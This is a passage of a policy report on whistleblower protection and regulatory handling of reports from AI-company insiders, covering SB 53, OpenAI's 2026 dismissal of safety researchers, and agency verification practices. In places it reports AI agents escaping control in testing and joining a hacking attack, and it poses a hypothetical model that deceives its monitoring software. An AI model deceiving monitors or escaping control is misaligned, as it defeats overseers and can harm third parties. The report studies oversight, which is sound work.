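Figures on American retaliation complaints are discouraging, but they should be read with care. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that whistleblowers obtained a favourable outcome in about 21% of the complaints that the Labor Department decided in the 2007 fiscal year, nearly always through a settlement. Richard Moberly, a law professor who studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases, found that employees won 3.6% of cases decided at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals.

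These numbers are old, and they do not show that an employee with a good case has a 4% chance of winning. Complaining to the Labor Department costs nothing, so it receives many weak cases, while employers often settle strong ones privately. Many complaints also failed because the law did not cover the person who filed them. Gitau and colleagues cite a protest by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases. It rejected many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, a gap Congress closed in 2010. A narrow definition, such as SB 53's "covered employee", can similarly defeat an AI worker's claim before anyone examines the company's motives.

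The SEC's award programme has better results, but only for the few who receive awards. The agency pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024, according to its annual report, it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since the programme began in 2011, an average of about $5 million each. In the 2024 fiscal year it paid about $255 million to 47 people and received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

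### Would awards suit AI?

The case for awards is that other remedies only restore what a whistleblower lost, and usually not all of it. Someone who expects to forfeit shares and become unwelcome at the few companies that do her kind of work may need a financial incentive to speak. Awards also attract lawyers, who screen out weak claims because they are paid only if a case succeeds. Three-quarters of the successful whistleblowers in the SEC's programme had first reported the problem internally, although critics had feared that the programme would stop employees from doing so.

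The SEC's model fits AI law badly, however, because it pays whistleblowers a share of a fine, and only when the fine exceeds $1 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so a single penalty could never trigger an award. Without that threshold, a whistleblower would still receive at most $300,000. The employee in case A would get nothing even then, because a lawful release produces no fine. The New York City bill that would share AI companies' fines with whistleblowers has the same limitation.

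A large award could also cause harm. An employee might let a small breach grow in the hope of a larger award, and that delay is more dangerous with an AI model than with an accounting fraud. The award would give a company's lawyers an easy way to attack her motives, and officials with few technical staff could struggle to handle many speculative tips. Many safety researchers say they care more about the danger than the money, so the promise of an income while a claim is pending may persuade them more than the remote chance of a fortune. A government could pay that income directly, or offer a fixed award for information that leads to the repair of a dangerous model, whether or not anyone pays a fine.

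### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. All three had argued for preserving "monitorability", the ability to check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni tested models for behaviour their developers had not intended, and Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

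The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, where OpenAI's chief scientist could see it. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Greenblatt was also helping METR analyse the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

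On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

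OpenAI says that the researchers broke "clear policies" on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They added that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", which the company has not described publicly. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

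The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not leak the Astra story, which had undermined their own work on limits for such designs. Their individual accounts differ:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes that the real reason was his warnings, over several months, that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.
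- **Balesni** says that he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. By his account, OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, and she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

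Both sides agree that some of the three exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt and that Wang could read an executive's email. They disagree about what the researchers shared, whether they had permission and why OpenAI acted. What they shared will be hard to settle because the deleted messages can neither prove nor rule out a leak. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Balesni has allowed for an innocent explanation, writing that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

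In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to embed outside assessors as it had promised, preserve monitorability and write clear rules for working with safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back or for money. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked for answers by 13 November on what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

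Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not end the relationship. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the three was Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found, and METR had by then hired Greenblatt. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no record, the public may therefore never hear of it.

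California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the same day over the Hugging Face incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. The suit may reveal internal documents, but neither claim would compensate a dismissed employee.

### How SB 53 would apply

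If the three brought a claim under SB 53, they would probably count as covered employees because they worked on safety. Their first difficulty would be that the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely because of how he talked to METR, as he says it told him, that would not be retaliation under SB 53, even if talking to METR was his job. Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt would be unprotected for the same reason.

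They would have to rely on what they told people inside the company. Korbak says he raised concerns internally, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. An executive with authority over him is a protected recipient, and a director probably is too. The content of what they said is a greater problem. A court might see a proposal that all companies avoid a type of design as policy advice rather than a report of a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. A warning that a particular model had become too hard to monitor, backed by test results and a promise in the company's safety framework, would be much stronger.

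Casar's letter contains an example closer to what SB 53 protects. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Constantin does not name the two employees or report anything connecting them with the dismissals.

If the researchers' internal warnings were protected, showing that OpenAI knew about them would be easy. The researchers would then need to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissals, but not that they were the main reason. They could point to the short interval between the warnings and the dismissals, the lack of written reasons, and any colleague who used Signal in the same way and kept their job. OpenAI could reply that the leak investigation explains the timing, and that it signed contracts with outside evaluators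 weeks later.

OpenAI would then have to produce evidence it has so far kept private. If its investigators found messages passing confidential designs to an outsider, it could probably show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the sender anyway. If they found only an unapproved app and an email opened by mistake, this would be much harder to show, especially because OpenAI describes itself as extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The outcome could differ for each of the three.

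Section 1102.5 also covers employees who the company believes may report lawbreaking to the government, which might give the researchers another argument. Bonta's office served its subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, the day before the dismissals. The timing proves little, because the leak investigation had begun weeks earlier and the researchers' letter does not mention any contact with his office. But a court could order OpenAI to hand over any messages showing whether anyone there worried that the researchers would contact Bonta's office.

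### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. In January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Even if it was related, SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because harm to teenagers from sexual content is not one of the catastrophic risks it lists. She would have needed to rely on section 1102.5 and connect her warning to a breach of some other law.

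OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had earlier sent board members a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and he said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. SB 53, which did not exist then, now requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how it secures unreleased model weights. An employee who sent such a memo today would therefore have a better chance of protection if the memo identified a safeguard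 the company had promised but failed to provide.

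## Receiving a report and acting on it

An agency that receives a report from an AI insider has to find out whether it is true without exposing the source. The agency usually has to get this information from a company that knows far more than it does. Whistleblower laws set out in detail what employers may not do but contain much less detail on what the agency must do after it receives a report.

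### The agency's steps

A competent office would handle a report roughly as follows:

1. **Acknowledge it.** The office gives the source a case number and a safe way to exchange messages. A source who hears nothing may assume that nobody read the report and go to the press.
2. **Protect the source's identity.** Staff keep the name apart from the allegation. Before each question to the company, they check whether the question would reveal who prompted it.
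3. **Judge the urgency.** A dangerous model due for release on Friday cannot wait behind a missing document.
4. **Check jurisdiction.** If another agency has the right powers, the office passes the report on, preferably with the source's consent.
5. **Verify the claim.** Someone who can read a model evaluation compares the report with records, ideally including some that the company does not control.
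6. **Use legal powers.** The office can order the company to preserve documents, demand them, or go to court.
7. **Report back.** The source can often tell whether the company's explanation is plausible.
8. **Publish what it can.** Even bare totals let legislators see whether the system works.

If the danger is imminent, the office may have to use its powers before it finishes verifying the claim.

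### A credible report that failed: Markopolos and Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission's handling of Bernard Madoff is a well-documented failure to verify a good report. Madoff ran a huge Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to match Madoff's returns, concluded that nobody could earn them honestly. He complained to the SEC in 2000 and 2001, and in 2005 he sent a much longer submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy needed more options contracts than the market contained. Madoff confessed only in December 2008, when he was running out of money to repay investors.

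In August 2009 the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of them competent. After Markopolos's 2005 submission, the agency gave the case to staff with little relevant experience. They discounted him partly because he was neither an insider nor an investor, and closed the case after Madoff agreed to register as an investment adviser.

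A few questions to outsiders could have exposed Madoff. Kotz found that one team had drafted a request to the industry's self-regulatory body for independent trading data, but never sent it because the team thought the data would take too long to review. Two SEC offices also examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until he told them.

The most useful lesson for AI is to check a claim against records that somebody else holds. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had its own evidence of what OpenAI's agents had done. But such checks will often be harder for an AI regulator than they were for the SEC, because clearing houses and counterparties also keep records of share trades. The records of a safety test on an unreleased model may exist only inside the company that ran it. The regulator then needs the power to obtain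 those records, and staff who can tell whether they are complete.

### A standing system: the nuclear allegation programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, routinely handles warnings from workers. Its staff handbook, Management Directive 8.8, defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated activity, "the validity of which has not been established". A worker therefore does not have to prove a claim before the agency opens a case.

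The NRC numbers each case, and the source deals with a designated coordinator. A review board normally meets within about 30 days to decide how to proceed. The NRC sends the source a letter restating her concerns so she can correct any misunderstanding. She then gets an update if the case lasts more than six months, and a closing letter with the findings. The board may ask the plant's owner to investigate, but it normally doesn't if the request would identify the source or if the managers she accuses would handle it. The NRC can also send its own inspectors, some of whom work permanently at each operating plant.

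The programme handled several hundred allegations a year during the 2010s, and the NRC publishes annual reviews of the trends. The agency treats fear of speaking up as a safety problem. In March 2016 it wrote formally to the Tennessee Valley Authority after finding that control room operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns. In August 2020 it proposed fining the same company about $600,000 for retaliating against two employees.

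The case numbers, the letter restating the concern, the review board and the rules on contacting the company would all work for AI. They need little technology or money, and no new powers. The resident inspectors are harder to copy because they depend on a licensing system, under which the NRC can shut a reactor down. Nuclear inspectors can also compare a plant with detailed technical specifications, whereas experts still disagree about what a safe frontier model looks like. But an AI office would oversee only a handful of companies, while the NRC oversees dozens of reactors and thousands of other licensees.

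### California's two recipients

Covered employees can report to the attorney general, while companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. As late as July 2025, the bill would have had the attorney general run the incident system too, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The emergency office is a natural place to report an incident that threatens lives, but it cannot sue a company that fails to report one.

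Each office therefore holds information that the other needs. If an employee tells the attorney general that her company hid an incident, the quickest way to check is to see whether the emergency office received a report. The enacted text in AGORA allows each office to send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the other, as well as to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not require it. Without an agreement to share, the two offices could repeat the SEC's mistake of working on the same company separately. LawAI urges them to collaborate closely. As a simple start, the emergency office could give the attorney general a monthly list of who had filed and when.

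California's public records exemption covers incident reports to the emergency office, companies' summaries of risk from internal use, and covered employees' reports. It does not expressly cover reports to the attorney general's hotline from anyone else, such as a software engineer. Other exemptions, like those for investigative files, might keep those reports private. The exemption binds only California, so once the state passes a report to the federal government, federal disclosure law applies, even though the employee chose to report to California. That law has its own protections for trade secrets and confidential sources.

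### What each office can compel

The attorney general can issue subpoenas under the general investigative powers of state department heads, and a court can enforce them. The OpenAI case shows that this power is useful but slow. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

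Even so, Bonta learned something that OpenAI had not published. The company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The two figures may rest on different definitions, and the court has not yet tested the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

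Most of those 80 incidents probably did not have to be reported to the emergency office, because few likely met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. California therefore learned the larger number through a subpoena after a public attack, not through its reporting system.

The emergency office has much weaker powers. LawAI finds that it lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and SB 53 does not expressly let it demand logs or interview staff. The office can ask the company questions, accept an amended report, or refer the matter to the attorney general. Companies that redact documents they publish under SB 53 must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena can demand them.

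Reports of dangers that break no law are harder to act on, since the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 only for breaches. LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Bonta's public nuisance claim against OpenAI could matter here, because a nuisance claim asks a court to end a harm to the community and does not depend on a breach of a specific AI law. If the court accepts it, the attorney general may have a way to act on a report like the one in case A. But the OpenAI claim follows a real attack, and a court might be slower to restrain a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

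### Staff, expertise and the Carnegie recommendations

The emergency office has gained some expertise by hiring Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study. The office's former director, Mark Ghilarducci, advised on that study. The first page of the OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which suggests that he can staff a large lawsuit. It is not publicly known how many people in either office can judge a model evaluation.

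The number of specialists in an office limits how many reports the state can check. Suppose an office has two specialists who each work 220 days a year, and it receives 150 reports. If each report takes half a day to read, the specialists spend 75 days reading and have 365 left. At ten days for each full check, they can check 36 reports. The office would have to put aside more than 100 others, so how it chooses reports matters as much as how well it checks them. A sensible rule would give priority to reports that involve a near deadline and name a specific document.

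Ziosi and her co-authors list this kind of triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, along with which companies the rules cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be. They also recommend that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The recommendation about incidents fits the OpenAI figures well.

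Outside auditors could supply some of the missing skill. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and bars them from auditing their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved verification organisations. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. Registration was due to become mandatory in 2029, but Newsom has since ordered agencies to move some deadlines up by about a year.

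An auditor who hopes to work with a laboratory again may hesitate to help the state prove a case against it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The article also describes proposals that four experts made to Newsom in November. The experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would reduce the pressure. They also recommended cutting the deadline for critical incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Under another proposal, the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

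Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. With these powers, officials could act on an urgent and credible report without first winning a lawsuit. But Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these powers are recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

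### The annual reports

From 1 January 2027, both offices must report each year to the Legislature and the governor. The emergency office will cover critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will cover reports from covered employees. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

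These reports could reveal very little, because they have to cover only what the office has reviewed since the previous report. An attorney general who received 40 reports and reviewed five could satisfy the law by describing the five, without telling the Legislature about the other 35. Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. If the emergency office described an incident in which a model had deceived its monitors, reporters would probably work out whose model it was, so the office may prefer to publish only the number of incidents.

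Both offices could publish figures that identify no one, such as how many reports they received, how long they took to reply, how many they referred elsewhere and how many they closed without contacting the company. Legislators could then judge whether employees trust the system and whether anyone reads their reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the group is right, these figures are among the best measures of whether the law works.

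### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office receives tips and can also use the Commission's enforcement powers, combining roles that California divides. The Commission is the sole enforcer of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

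| What the law or office provides | California attorney general | California Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to acknowledge a staff report | None | None | Seven working days |
| Power to obtain evidence | Subpoena | None in SB 53 | Documents and access to the model |
| Power to stop a danger | Must ask a court | None clear | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
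| Feedback to the source | No duty | No duty | Within three months, or six in exceptional cases |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on actual harm, which would leave out many break-ins. The Commission's guidelines widen the range of incidents it expects to hear about by including serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI presents this as a workaround, and a company could argue in court that the guidelines go further than the law. No whistleblower's report has yet publicly tested the office's strong powers.

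### Case C, step by step

The engineer in case C tells the emergency office that a model deceived its monitoring software and that the company did not report this within 15 days. The office's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. He can supply all of these, at least from what his colleagues have told him. But he presumably counts as a member of the public, and the office need not review reports from the public, so his could go unread.

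Suppose an official acts on the engineer's report. The matter is urgent because the model is still running inside the company. The official can check the office's own files for a report from the company without contacting anyone, which also protects the engineer. If the company has filed one, the official can close the engineer's complaint about the deadline and then check whether the two accounts match.

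If the files contain nothing, the official still cannot conclude that the company broke the law. The company may say that it discovered the deception only last week, that the model was responding to a test designed to provoke deception, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The official could check the first two claims against the logs but would need an expert to assess the third. METR and similar groups have testified that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If this company does the same, its record of the deception may come from the system that the model deceived.

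The emergency office has no clear power to demand the logs. To get them, it would have to refer the case to the attorney general, which it may decide not to do. The attorney general can issue a subpoena, but a company that resists could delay the case for months. If the company names a possible source in its reply, officials should avoid confirming the name.

Nobody has to tell the engineer the result, although he might notice that the company handed over logs from the wrong monitoring system. The emergency office's annual report should include the incident if the office reviewed it. The attorney general's report does not have to mention him, because he is not a covered employee.

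The insider can avoid the worst delay by sending the same account to both offices on the same day, which section 1102.5 of the Labor Code allows. He should name the monitoring system, the approximate time and the person who handles incident reports, so that investigators can subpoena particular records.

### What officials have done so far

Officials increasingly cite AI insiders, but there is little public evidence that an insider's confidential report has led to enforcement. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta's office said that he and other attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, partly because of warnings from insiders. The office asked anyone with information about the incidents under investigation to use the department's online reporting page, but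 did not mention the whistleblower hotline or the law that protects employees who come forward.

The complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This supports Bonta's argument that the danger is urgent, but it proves nothing about the July attack. His detailed allegations in the opening pages rest largely on the attack itself, OpenAI's public statements and its admissions to his investigators. Other inquiries followed the attack. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and requests for information from a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird.

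Several earlier disclosures have no known outcome. The SEC has not announced any finding on the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. No agency has publicly confirmed or rejected William Saunders's testimony about the company's access controls, although the records that would settle it probably still exist. No official has published a finding on the report that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July attack.

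An agency that says nothing publicly after receiving a report may have found the report wrong, fixed the problem privately, or kept quiet to protect the source, which also means not crediting her publicly. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from one in which nobody opened the report. The attorney general's first annual report, due in January 2027, could begin to show the difference if it includes the reports his office received as well as those it reviewed.
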